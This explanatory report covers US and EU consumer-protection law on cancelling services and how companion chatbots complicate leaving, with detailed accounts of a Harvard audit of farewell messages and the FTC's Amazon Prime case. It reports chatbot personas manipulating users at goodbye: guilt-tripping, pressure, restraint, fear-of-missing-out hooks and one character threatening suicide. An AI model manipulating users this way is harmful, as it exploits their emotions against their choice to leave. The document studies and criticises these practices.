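# Consumer-protection rules on easy exit and conversational AI products

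## What it means to leave a service, and why chatbots complicate it

Under consumer-protection law in the United States and the European Union, a company that lets people join in a few clicks may not make it hard for them to leave. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with newspapers, shopping memberships and software subscriptions in mind. Conversational AI products, or chatbots, can make leaving hard in another way. A companion app, a chatbot sold mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, answers as a character. When the user wants to go, the app can generate a reply in which that character pleads, argues or sulks.

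### Dark patterns and the roach motel

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, to the provider's benefit. European Union texts also call this "deceptive design". Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer in Britain, coined the term in the summer of 2010 while collecting examples for a conference talk. In *Dark Patterns*, Brignull (2010) distinguished these designs from bad design caused by laziness or error, and from outright scams. He focused on tricks used by respectable companies, such as an airline that slips insurance into a customer's basket or a mailing list that demands a long-forgotten password before anyone can unsubscribe. His list became a website, and according to Deceptive Patterns' *Dr Harry Brignull*, its vocabulary has since passed from designers into law.

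The dark pattern closest to the problem of leaving is the roach motel, a service that is easy to enter and hard to leave, named after a pest trap. Deceptive Patterns' *Hard to cancel*, the current entry in Brignull's catalogue, lists the usual methods: a hidden cancellation option, a compulsory phone call, and a process so long that people give up and go on paying. UXP2's *Obstruction*, a page from a research group that classifies dark patterns, places the roach motel in a wider category, defined as "making an interaction more difficult than it inherently needs to be" to discourage it. UXP2's description covers closing an account as well as cancelling a service.

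Other obstacles work through wording. "Confirm-shaming" means wording the button that declines an offer so that clicking it is slightly humiliating. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) gives the example "No, I like paying full price". A retention offer, also known in the trade as a "save", is a discount, warning or argument that a company presents to a customer who has asked to cancel. Some companies make several in a row. In 2021 the Norwegian Consumer Council documented a twelve-step route out of Amazon Prime, with reminders of lost benefits, an offer of cheaper annual billing and an invitation to pause.

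Having to talk to someone made cancelling harder even before chatbots were involved. In November 2021 a reader could subscribe to the *New York Times* with a button but had to phone or message a customer-service agent to cancel. Brignull, who describes trying this in Deceptive Patterns' *Chapter 19*, took seven minutes to cancel. The agent asked why he was leaving, then used his answer to begin what he presumed was a scripted attempt to change his mind. Another customer published the transcript of a 17-minute chat.

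### Three exits

"Leaving" can mean three different acts, and a rule that protects one of them may do nothing for the others.

- **Ending the conversation** is stopping a chat. Someone types "got to go, dinner's ready" and puts the phone down.
- **Ending the subscription** is stopping recurring payment. A newspaper reader turns off the monthly charge and perhaps goes on reading the free articles.
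- **Closing the account** is deleting the account with everything in it. Someone leaves a social network and takes down ten years of photographs and messages.

A companion-app user can say goodnight every evening for a year without cancelling, or stop paying and keep chatting on the free version. Character.AI, an app for talking to a very wide range of AI characters, addressed billing and account deletion separately when its owner filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In its notice to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told subscribers under one heading that billing continued unchanged, and under another reminded all users that they could delete their accounts or export their data.

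When users close a companion app account, they lose the character as well as the service, which makes it different from cancelling a newspaper. Character.AI made use of this in a pop-up shown to users who tried to delete their accounts. The pop-up, reproduced in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), asked whether they were sure, warned "You'll lose everything", and listed "the love that we shared" among the losses. One user in the study found the "we" manipulative and thought it would make children reconsider at the last moment. The study drew on 334 Reddit entries about people's own compulsive chatbot use, so it cannot show how common that reaction is. But the pop-up itself is not in doubt, and it is odd for an account-deletion notice to be worded as if a lover had written it.

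Older law deals mainly with ending a subscription. California's Automatic Renewal Law, which Brignull quotes, requires a business that accepts sign-ups online to let customers cancel online too, without steps that "obstruct or delay" them. The *New York Times* paid more than $5 million to settle a class action based mainly on that statute. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal bans on unfair and deceptive business practices, announced tougher enforcement against dark patterns. According to Wikipedia's *Dark pattern*, it asked for clear information, express consent and simple cancellation. All of these requirements are tied to a payment. One likely reason is that a regulator can add up losses from charges, which have amounts and dates, whereas an extra half-hour of conversation has no set price.

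The best-documented pressure from companion chatbots comes when a user tries to end a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues found emotionally manipulative replies to 37% of the goodbyes they tested on popular companion apps. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, a checklist issued in March 2026, the European consumer federation BEUC distinguishes dark patterns, which often cost people money, from "addictive design", which maximises the time they spend and increasingly harms their mental health. A chatbot's plea for the user to stay doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it manipulates a choice, as a dark pattern does, but takes up the user's time, as addictive design does. BEUC also complains that central parts of EU consumer law are more than 20 years old.

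### The persona and the business behind it

A persona is the character, with a name, manner and apparent feelings, that an AI system presents to the user. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes a general assistant, which answers a question and is done, from a companion, which has a persistent character, a continuing relationship with the user and a memory of earlier talks. Regulators have not always kept to that distinction. In September 2025 the FTC demanded information from seven companies about their companion products. Its *Order to File a Special Report* defines a companion character as a "behavioral and communicative profile or persona" that governs how the product responds to users, and its definition of a companion product includes programs that offer educational or professional advice. According to Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their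 Impact on Children*, the recipients included OpenAI and Alphabet as well as Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI.

The order also requires each company to report how it makes money, and lists subscriptions, advertising, in-app purchases and the use or sale of user data as examples. De Freitas and colleagues argue that subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases all reward longer engagement. That is broadly right, though the reward differs by source of income.

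Character.AI's bankruptcy has made figures for one such business public. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports the chief executive's sworn figures. The app had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. In August 2026, subscriptions brought in $2.8 million. Advertising, which the company introduced only in mid-2025, brought in about $2.5 million that month, five times as much as in July 2025. Advertising income depends on people being in the app, so the company loses an hour of possible advertising when a user says goodnight at ten instead of eleven.

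Flat monthly subscriptions create a different incentive. Computing made up about 45% of Character.AI's costs, and the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) notes that computing costs rise with every conversation. The most profitable subscriber would therefore pay every month and chat very little. The company still has a reason to keep subscribers attached, since people who stop caring about a character presumably stop paying for it, but it benefits more from preventing cancellations than from prolonging chats. This does not prove that anyone at Character.AI designed a character's goodbye around revenue.

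In-app purchases turn attachment into money more directly. Maoxiang, a companion app from the Chinese company ByteDance, sells a monthly plan for 25 yuan, a virtual currency called "cat food" at 100 units for one yuan, and paid story chapters. Huxiu's *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026 Maoxiang earned more than any other generative-AI app on Chinese iPhones, including Doubao, ByteDance's far more popular assistant. Its users averaged only 14.8 minutes a day, so such an app can make money without long sessions. Huxiu attributes their spending to the time and feeling they had already put in, and mentions one user who spent nearly 1,000 yuan in three months.

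When a user closes an account, the company can lose valuable data. Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million in November 2026 for Character.AI's user data, including accounts and chat logs. Forty-two state attorneys general moved to block the sale. They said more than 21 million American accounts had sensitive chat histories, and that 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to minors. The same bidder won the consumer platform on 2 December with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Ending a subscription does not remove a user's private chats from a company's files. Closing the account may, if the company actually deletes them. In its order, the FTC asks each company how long it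 keeps data after a user has requested deletion.

### Obstacles made of words

A hidden button is the same for everyone, but a chatbot can tailor its reply to what the user has just typed, answering "I have to sleep" with one argument for staying and "I'm seeing friends" with another. The *New York Times* agent could do that too, but companies have to pay agents, so they reserve them for customers who are about to stop paying. A chatbot can try to keep the user at every goodbye for the cost of one more message.

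The chatbot may also remember months of what a user has confided. Shen and colleagues suggest that remembered conversations make users feel better understood and encourage further use. The chatbot could also use these memories to discourage a user from leaving. If she once wrote that she dreads an empty flat, a reply to her goodnight could mention the flat. How often this happens is unclear. The lines that De Freitas and colleagues collected came after only four exchanges, and most, such as "You're leaving already?", need no memory of the user.

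A persona differs from a cancellation page mainly because it hides the seller. A customer who reads "You will lose free delivery" knows who wrote it and why. "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave", another example from De Freitas and colleagues, presents the provider's commercial interest as the character's own distress. People who say goodbye expect to part politely, and leaving someone who is upset feels rude even when that someone is software. The line feels the same to the user whether the company chose it or the model picked it up in training.

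Still, the user can close the app. The plea adds no steps and hides no button, so it fits badly under a definition of obstruction based on how hard a task has become. Some users may also want the plea. One person in the data of Shen and colleagues fell in love with a character called "Clingy GF", which the app had recommended, and a character presented as clingy should arguably protest when the user leaves. That objection has some force when the user is ending the conversation, because the plea may be part of a fiction the user chose, but very little when the user is ending the subscription, because the fiction doesn't require the character to discuss billing.

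Legal definitions of dark patterns don't clearly cover what a chatbot says. California's privacy law, quoted in All About Cookies' *What Are Dark Patterns?*, defines a dark pattern as a "user interface" with the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decision-making, or choice". A chatbot character's reply can impair a choice, but it is less clear whether the reply is part of the interface or only something the interface displays. The FTC's order avoids this problem because it covers a product's "output", which includes statements it makes "to continue the conversation" and messages that draw a user back to the app. However, the order only collects information and doesn't prohibit any practices.

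The prohibitions rest on a few older ideas. US law defines deception as a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It defines unfairness as conduct likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. EU law calls a practice unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and distorts consumers' economic decisions. EU law also has a category of aggressive practices, which significantly impair a consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. A negative option is a sale in which the seller treats the customer's silence as consent to further charges, such as a subscription that renews automatically.

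Rules on negative options can only concern payment. The other ideas are broad enough to cover a chatbot character's plea to stay, but someone would have to show that a user who could have closed the app at any moment suffered an injury, or made a decision, of a kind the law recognizes. The two questions for every rule and case are therefore which exit it protects and whether it covers what a chatbot says as well as how its buttons work.

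## What companion apps say when a user says goodbye

Most of the evidence on how companion apps respond to a goodbye comes from one working paper by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two co-authors. The paper deals with ending a conversation, and hardly at all with subscriptions or accounts. The researchers first counted how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. They then collected 1,200 farewell messages, which are the persona's replies to a goodbye, and ran three experiments to test whether the manipulative ones keep people chatting.

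### People who say goodbye to a chatbot

Most users close the app without saying goodbye. The researchers searched three sets of conversations for 60 parting phrases, including "gtg" and "ttyl". They found one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot online since 2008, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a companion app for wellbeing. They also found one in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from their own earlier experiment on loneliness, in which 314 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes a day.

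Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and more than half of the longest conversations contained one. The paper concludes that more involved users are more likely to announce that they are leaving. Length alone may explain part of this pattern, because the search covered whole conversations and a chat of 100 messages has more places for a "bye" to appear than a chat of ten.

A goodbye is useful to a company that earns money from engagement. In the Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025), De Freitas called it "a voluntary signal" that the user is about to leave. An ordinary website has to infer this from mouse movements.

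### The audit of six apps

The researchers chose six apps from the Google Play Store: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Character.AI, Chai, Replika and Flourish. They included Flourish for contrast because they expected it not to manipulate users. Its owner is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user and made small talk for four exchanges. The researchers then sent a goodbye picked at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app. They opened a new account for every Replika conversation and picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so that nothing carried over from earlier chats.

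Two of the researchers read the replies, developed six categories of manipulation from them, and sorted the replies into those categories. The percentages below are shares of the manipulative replies only. They add up to 107%, presumably because some replies combined two tactics.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is going too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
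| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the character | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | Holds out a reward for staying | "By the way I took a selfie today" | 15.5% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Implies the user needs permission to go | The character grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13.4% |
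| Ignoring the intent to exit | Carries on as if there had been no goodbye | The character goes on with its story | 3.2% |

Manipulative replies made up 59% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, while Flourish produced none. The researchers take this to mean that manipulative design is not inevitable, which is surely right as a claim about what is technically possible. Flourish's result is weaker evidence that the business model causes the behaviour, because Flourish differs from the other five apps in purpose and tone as well as in how it makes money.

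The two coders agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability score of at least 0.91 out of 1 for every app. This shows only that they applied the categories in the same way. People can still disagree about whether "Why? Are you going somewhere?" is manipulation or ordinary chat, since a friend might well say it. A sceptic could exclude the milder categories, but emotional neglect and restraint would still account for up to 13% of goodbyes on the five commercial apps, according to the paper's percentages.

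### Why the overall rate changed

The overall rate of manipulative replies differs between versions of the paper and within the 2025 text, which gives 43% in the abstract, "nearly half" in the closing discussion and 37.4% in the results section. Only the 37.4% can be checked against the counts for each app, which total 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000 when Flourish is excluded. Including Flourish lowers the rate to 31%. The paper does not explain the 43%, which may be left over from an earlier calculation that also excluded Chai, since the remaining four apps (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika and Character.AI) average 43.4%.

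In their abstract for an April 2026 Harvard webinar, De Freitas and colleagues write "over one-third", which fits 37.4%. The lower figure therefore looks like a correction to the summary, not a sign that the apps did less to keep users from leaving in 2026 than in 2025.

Some press coverage also mistook a share of goodbyes for a share of apps. Tangermann, in *Harvard Research Finds That AI Is Emotionally Manipulating You*, wrote that almost half of the most popular companion apps use these tactics. Five of the six apps used them, each in reply to only some goodbyes. The rate is also not a share of conversations. If people said goodbye on the commercial apps about as often as on Flourish or Cleverbot, roughly 4% to 9% of conversations would include a manipulative farewell message. The study did not measure how often people say goodbye on the commercial apps.

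### What "14 times" measures

The researchers preregistered the experiments, filing their analysis plans before they collected the data. In the first, on 24 May 2025, 1,161 adults from an online research panel chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4 to resemble the commercial apps. Participants then saw a notice that their required time was over and that they should say goodbye. They chose one of three goodbyes, and Jessie answered with one of six lines.

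People in the control group got a friendly send-off that began "Goodbye and take care". The other five groups each got a line that the researchers had taken from the audit, one for every tactic except ignoring the goodbye. A prominent "End Conversation" button then appeared, but participants could keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid a small bonus for the extra time but did not mention it beforehand, so it could not have been anyone's reason for staying.

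All five lines kept people longer than the friendly send-off did. The most effective by far was the appeal to fear of missing out: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it went on to send 3.60 messages on average, compared with 0.23 in the control group. The claim that manipulative farewell messages raise engagement by "up to 14×" comes from this comparison. The first number is nearly 16 times the second, so the 14× figure seems to be the increase over the baseline, rounded down. The same method yields the paper's other two figures, six times more words and five times more time.

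The multiple is so large because the baseline is close to zero. The control group averaged 0.23 messages after saying goodbye, so at least three-quarters of them sent none. In absolute terms, the most effective line produced a little over three extra messages, of about five words each, and 82 extra seconds. The other four lines kept people for 26 to 47 extra seconds. "You're leaving already?" is an example of the most common tactic on the apps, and Jessie's version of that tactic was among the least effective, at 27 seconds.

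Much of this extra "engagement" consisted of people trying to leave. The results count a second goodbye as a message, just like a new topic. In a review of 250 conversations in which the person wrote at least once more after Jessie's reply, the person repeated that they were going in 75.4% and was polite about it in 42.8%. After a reply in which Jessie grabbed them by the arm, one person offered to talk again after eight that evening.

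A regulator who had to prove substantial injury would struggle to do so with an 82-second delay. The delays could add up for someone who says goodnight to the same character every evening, but only if the character's reply kept delaying them. The experiment tested the reply only once on each person, so it does not show whether the effect lasts.

The second experiment, in early June 2025, tested whether the length of the earlier conversation matters. This time the sample of 1,160 was nationally representative of the United States. Half of the participants chatted for five minutes and half for 15, and then received either a neutral goodbye or the "one more thing" line. The line worked again, and equally well after five minutes as after 15. So its effect does not depend on a bond with the character, or at least not on one that can form within 15 minutes.

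### Curiosity, anger and enjoyment

After the chat, participants in the first experiment rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when Jessie answered their goodbye, and how interested they had been in continuing for fun. A mediation analysis then tested statistically whether the message changed a feeling and whether that feeling in turn went with a change in behaviour.

Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed after the "one more thing" line. Under all five tactics, anger was associated with more messages and more words but not more time, which is consistent with people sending short replies to rebuke the chatbot. One participant wrote, "Are you threatening me?" Enjoyment did not explain any of these effects. In the second experiment, people who got the "one more thing" line expected about as much enjoyment as those who got the neutral goodbye, but their curiosity was 15 to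 18 points higher on a 100-point scale. This matters for consumer law because a company could otherwise argue that its customers stayed because they were enjoying themselves.

The evidence that curiosity explains the effect is less complete than the summary suggests. In the second experiment, curiosity accounted for only six or seven seconds and about a quarter of a message per person, far less than the 82 seconds the same line added in the first experiment. The rest may be conversational habit, since people usually ask what it is when someone says they have one more thing to tell them.

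Guilt made no difference either, contrary to the usual picture of these apps. The reply containing the line that headlines quote, "I exist solely for you, remember?", held people for less time than any other reply. This was partly expected, since guilt usually needs an established relationship and the participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes.

### What the tactics cost the company

After the first experiment, a participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's reply on Reddit, where others called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive" and compared it to former partners. The thread led the researchers to ask how these messages affect a company's reputation. In the third experiment, on 14 June 2025, 1,137 Americans read a two-line exchange on an app from an invented company, Companiona, without chatting themselves, and rated their reactions from 0 to 100.

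The table shows these ratings alongside the results of the first experiment. "Intent to quit" means wanting to stop using the app in future, and "bad word of mouth" means intending to complain about it to others.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages after goodbye | Seconds after goodbye | Intent to quit | Bad word of mouth | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 | 17 |
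| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 | 17 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 | 37 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 | 20 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 | 16 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 | 31 |

Farewell messages that used restraint or emotional neglect seriously harmed the company. Pressure to respond raised users' intent to quit and to complain, but not their wish to see the company sued. Appeals to fear of missing out kept users in the conversation by far the longest and did not harm the company on any measure. A company that tested its farewell messages for both engagement and complaints would therefore choose these appeals.

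De Freitas seems to have had that in mind when he advised developers, in an interview with the Harvard Gazette, to reconsider these tactics, or at least to consider "only using some of them rather than others". A regulator could conclude from the same table that complaints are a poor guide to which tactics work.

In an interview for Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas said that people are not very good at detecting fear-of-missing-out manipulation. His own participants, however, did rate the fear-of-missing-out line as more manipulative than the neutral one, but not so much that they wanted to quit or complain. De Freitas and colleagues report in their 2026 abstract that people who perceive a manipulative intent are less inclined to stay out of curiosity, so noticing the manipulation seems to give some protection.

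The ratings of legal risk deserve less weight. When participants were asked separately whether the company should be held liable, their answers averaged 58 out of 100 even for the neutral "Okay. That's all for now", which suggests that many participants were expressing a general view of AI companies. Answers to the two legal questions also correlated too weakly to be analysed together. In any case, public opinion about what a company deserves does not establish whether it broke the law.

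### How far the results carry

The "1,200 real farewells" in the abstract drew real replies from real apps, but a language model and a list of stock phrases stood in for the users, and each goodbye came after only four exchanges. Someone who has talked to the same Replika for two years might get a gentler reply or a much needier one. In the experiments, people also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, rather than for reasons of their own.

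The artificial setup could have made participants either more or less likely to stay than real customers. They were paid panel members who had no attachment to Jessie and good reason to move on to the next task, yet they still stayed. Real customers are more attached, but they also have other commitments that give them reason to leave.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) has since argued that attachment should make the effect stronger. It distinguishes between the comfort people seek from a companion and the care they feel moved to give when it appears distressed. A companion that pleads with the user to stay draws on both, so the user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who seems to need help. This is plausible, and it would explain why guilt had no effect in a 15-minute chat, where the user had no prior attachment.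 But it is still a prediction. To test it, researchers would have to run the farewell experiment on people with an established companion, or build up the attachment first.

All the experiments used adults, though many users of companion apps are teenagers. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on these apps, quotes a user whose character "responds as though it is upset" when the user announces an absence. The quotation confirms that the behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, but it does not show how often, or whether teenagers stay longer than adults do.

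The audit is also becoming dated. Jessie's lines came from it, so at least that part was done before 24 May 2025, and the companies have had a year and a half since then to change their models. There is some evidence that they have not thought much about endings. According to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which analysed discussions of lost companions on five Reddit forums, no major platform has deliberately designed for the end of a companion relationship, whether through a shutdown, a disruptive update or the user leaving. That finding does not show whether Talkie's characters still object to more than half of all goodbyes.

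### From goodnight to breaking up

Later evidence from actual users covers more than ending a conversation. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Nearly all were aged 18 to 25, and 13 also shared parts of their chat logs. The study shows what can happen once a relationship exists, but it is not a replication, because a rate can't be estimated from 16 volunteers, several of whom had already posted publicly about their experiences.

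Some of the companions' replies to a goodbye were mild. One man's companion, on ChatGPT, told him to enjoy his day at school and said it wanted to hear all about it that night. Such a reply lets the user leave but invites him back, so it is hard to place among the six tactics.

A woman using Character.AI tried to break up with a possessive character, which another user had based on a mentally ill figure from a book. It replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew the character was not a real person but was still frightened, and she told the researchers that she was now scared to try such a relationship again. A separate problem is who is responsible for such a message when another user designed the character.

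A Replika user had decided to delete the app after an exam, and the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". When she logged back in several years later for a study, her companion told her it had missed her. Her account and chat history were evidently still there.

Subscriptions remain the largest gap in the evidence. De Freitas and colleagues did not measure cancellations, and their participants had no subscriptions to cancel. They did ask about intent to quit, and the needy and coercive lines made people more inclined to leave the app for good. The "one more thing" line had no such effect. A company whose character regularly uses needy or coercive lines may therefore lose subscribers, if people act on their stated intentions.

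Chen and Hiniker found one direct link to payment, though it involved buying messages rather than cancelling a subscription. A woman's AI boyfriend would block her after an argument, and winning him back used up her daily allowance of free messages, after which she had to pay for more. Neither study tested how a character responds when a user says they are cancelling their subscription.

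## Amazon Prime and the US law on stopping recurring charges

US law protects ending a subscription better than any other kind of exit. The main federal statute is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), which covers negative options sold over the internet. In the best-known ROSCA case, the FTC sued Amazon over its cancellation process. Although that process consisted of web pages and had no persona, the case is still the best guide to the kinds of obstacles the statute can apply to.

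### Three duties and an undefined word

ROSCA bars a seller from charging for an online negative option unless the seller meets three conditions. The seller must clearly disclose all material terms before taking the customer's billing information, obtain the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges (U.S. Code, 2010).

The law treats a breach of ROSCA as a breach of an FTC rule, so the agency can seek civil penalties as well as refunds. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) against Amazon lists a maximum of $50,120 per violation. To obtain a penalty, the agency must also show that the company knew its conduct was unlawful, or that the circumstances fairly implied that it knew. With millions of subscribers, the theoretical maximum exceeds what any company could pay, which strengthens the agency's position in settlement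 talks. Even so, penalties are rare. When the FTC announced the Amazon settlement in September 2025, it said this was only the third ROSCA case in which it had obtained one.

The statute does not define "simple", set a maximum number of clicks or mention retention offers. One likely reason is that a general word can cover phone lines, websites and devices that nobody was selling in 2010. But a company can't be sure in advance whether its cancellation process is simple enough. Amazon made this complaint in its *Motion to Dismiss*, calling the FTC's "dark patterns" theory unconstitutionally vague. The FTC tried to spell out the duty in its click-to-cancel rule, but a federal appeals court struck that rule down on procedural grounds in July 2025. As Revision Legal's *Restore Online Shoppers Confidence Act Updates* notes, the decision left ROSCA itself unchanged.

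### The route through Iliad

Amazon Prime is a paid membership that renews automatically and offers fast delivery, video and music. According to the FTC, a customer could join with one or two clicks. To cancel online, the customer had to go through a process Amazon called "Iliad", the title of Homer's epic. Amazon launched Iliad in 2016 and kept it largely unchanged in the United States until about April 2023, shortly before the FTC sued.

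The FTC described the desktop cancellation process as "four-page, six-click, fifteen-option". The first page was the ordinary membership page, which customers reached through the eleventh link in the third column of a menu, and the other three made up Iliad itself.

| Page | What the customer saw | How to keep going |
|---|---|---|
| Membership page | A closed menu offering to share benefits, send a reminder or end the membership | Open "Manage Membership", then choose "End Membership" |
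| Iliad, page 1 | A look back at the customer's "journey with Prime", with links to deals, videos and music | "Continue to Cancel", between "Remind Me Later" and "Keep My Benefits" |
| Iliad, page 2 | Annual billing, student and low-income discounts, and a warning about lost benefits | "Continue to Cancel" again |
| Iliad, page 3 | Five choices: a reminder, keeping the membership, a pause, ending on the renewal date, or ending now | "End Now", at the bottom |

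The "End Membership" button opened the Iliad cancellation process but did not end the membership. Most of the other links and buttons took customers out of the process with their membership still active, so anyone who clicked on a discount or a film had to start again. Cancelling on a phone took at least eight pages and eight clicks. Customers who had joined through a Fire TV could not cancel on it.

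Only one of the five final choices cancelled the membership immediately, as the complaint stresses, but this makes the last page look worse than it was under ROSCA, which concerns recurring charges. "End on [date]" also switched off the renewal, though without a refund for the current period, and the pause stopped charges while it lasted. The stronger objection is to how much a customer had to get through before reaching any of these buttons.

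In December 2020, an internal Amazon group told a senior executive that customers had trouble finding Iliad and that some left partway through, wrongly believing they had cancelled. A 2021 memo contained the question, "How easy should we make it to cancel Prime?" Options in the memo included one-click cancellation for everyone, and a quick route for some customers with a longer one for others that made more attempts to persuade them to stay. According to the FTC, the two executives responsible made no changes at that point.

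### Length, diversion and wording

The FTC objected to Iliad's length, its diversions and some of its wording. Customers had to pass through several screens after asking to cancel. Animation and a contrasting blue drew their attention to "Remind me later" and "Keep my benefits". The FTC said the warning icons near the cancellation options evoked "anxiety and fear of loss".

The agency argued mainly that Iliad was long and diverted people from cancelling. It alleged that each design technique it found in Iliad "complicates" the process, which ties the complaint to ROSCA's requirement of a "simple" way to stop recurring charges. An upsetting sentence would breach ROSCA only if it made cancelling harder.

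The FTC accused Amazon of confirm-shaming only at sign-up. Until at least 2020, shoppers who declined Prime at checkout had to click a link reading "No thanks, I do not want fast, free delivery". The agency did not accuse Amazon of confirm-shaming in Iliad, the cancellation process, even though its warnings about lost benefits were also meant to make people hesitate. The closest thing to a persona's plea in the Amazon case therefore came at sign-up.

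After the 2023 redesign, cancelling still took five clicks on a desktop and six on a phone. The FTC objected that customers had to go through information that Amazon presented "solely to discourage cancellation". Under this theory, the content of a compulsory page matters, so counting clicks isn't enough to judge a cancellation process. The objection would be much weaker if a company put the same information, such as a discount, on a page customers could ignore.

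Amazon had a reasonable argument for Iliad, which showed people what they would lose by cancelling and how they might pay less. Someone who learns of a student discount while cancelling may be glad to stay. But Amazon measured Iliad's success by the number of cancellations it prevented, which does not distinguish customers who were persuaded to stay from those who gave up on cancelling. The FTC alleged that some of the people who entered Iliad without cancelling used no Prime service in the following 30 days, whereas people who have been persuaded to keep a service usually use it. The percentages are redacted in the public version of the complaint, so it does not show how common this was.

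### What the court decided before trial

In May 2024, Judge John Chun of the federal court in Seattle refused to dismiss the case. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Allows FTC's Lawsuit Over Amazon Prime's Sign-Up and Cancellation Procedure*, the court thought that six clicks and four screens complicated cancellation. That was enough to let the claim proceed, but the court did not find that Amazon had broken the law.

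The FTC won further rulings on 17 September 2025, five days before the trial. Courthouse News' *Judge deals Amazon costly defeat ahead of FTC trial* (2025) reports that Chun ruled that Prime was subject to ROSCA and that Amazon had violated the statute by collecting billing information before disclosing all the terms. Two executives could be personally liable for any violations the FTC went on to prove. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) records that Chun also rejected Amazon's vagueness argument.

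Chun did not decide whether Iliad was simple. MediaPost's *Amazon Violated Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, Judge Rules* quotes his view that there was a genuine dispute about whether "a reasonable consumer would understand the Iliad cancellation method to be simple". Amazon had pointed out that customers could also cancel through customer service or an online chat. The FTC's complaint had already alleged that Amazon required its agents to encourage callers to use Iliad.

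The parties settled on the fourth day of trial, so the jury never answered the question. The only ROSCA violation the court found concerned joining Prime. The case shows that the FTC had a strong enough claim about Iliad to put before a jury, but it does not prove that Iliad was illegal, although people often cite it as proof. It also shows that whether a process is "simple" can depend on how ordinary customers understand it, which lawyers would argue over with surveys and expert witnesses as well as screenshots.

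### The $2.5 billion settlement

Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and put $1.5 billion into a refund fund. It did not admit the allegations, except for a few stated in the order, and told the press that it and its executives had "always followed the law", as Smith (2025) reported in *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*.

The FTC said the fund would provide "full relief" to an estimated 35 million people affected by unwanted enrolment or obstructed cancellation. That description is generous, because the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) caps each refund at $51, less than four months of Prime at $14.99 a month. Someone who paid that rate for an unwanted year would get back less than a third of the money. Amazon must keep making payments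 until customers have received at least $1 billion, but it then gets back anything left in the fund. Amazon has until January 2027 to finish the refunds and until March 2027 to pay the second half of the penalty.

Most of the order's detailed design requirements apply to joining Prime. Amazon must provide a clear way to decline, without wording such as "no thanks, I don't want free shipping". It must mention Prime on the button that starts a membership, and show the price and the automatic renewal on the sign-up page. The cancellation requirements are more general. The process must not be "difficult, costly, confusing, or time consuming", and customers must be able to cancel through the medium they used to sign up.

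These four adjectives improve on "simple" but still leave much open to dispute. The order does not specify how many pages Amazon may use. It defines a "Save Offer" as any attempt to retain a customer who is trying to cancel, including by giving a reason to stay, which would easily cover a persona's argument against cancelling. But the order uses the term only to give refund eligibility to people who accepted such an offer inadvertently. It does not ban save offers or limit their number, so Amazon can still try to change a customer's mind, provided the attempt doesn't make cancellation difficult, costly, confusing or slow.

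The order binds Amazon for ten years and covers only Prime and any successor. It does not bind other companies, but they can use it to see what the FTC was willing to accept.

### When the obstacle is a conversation

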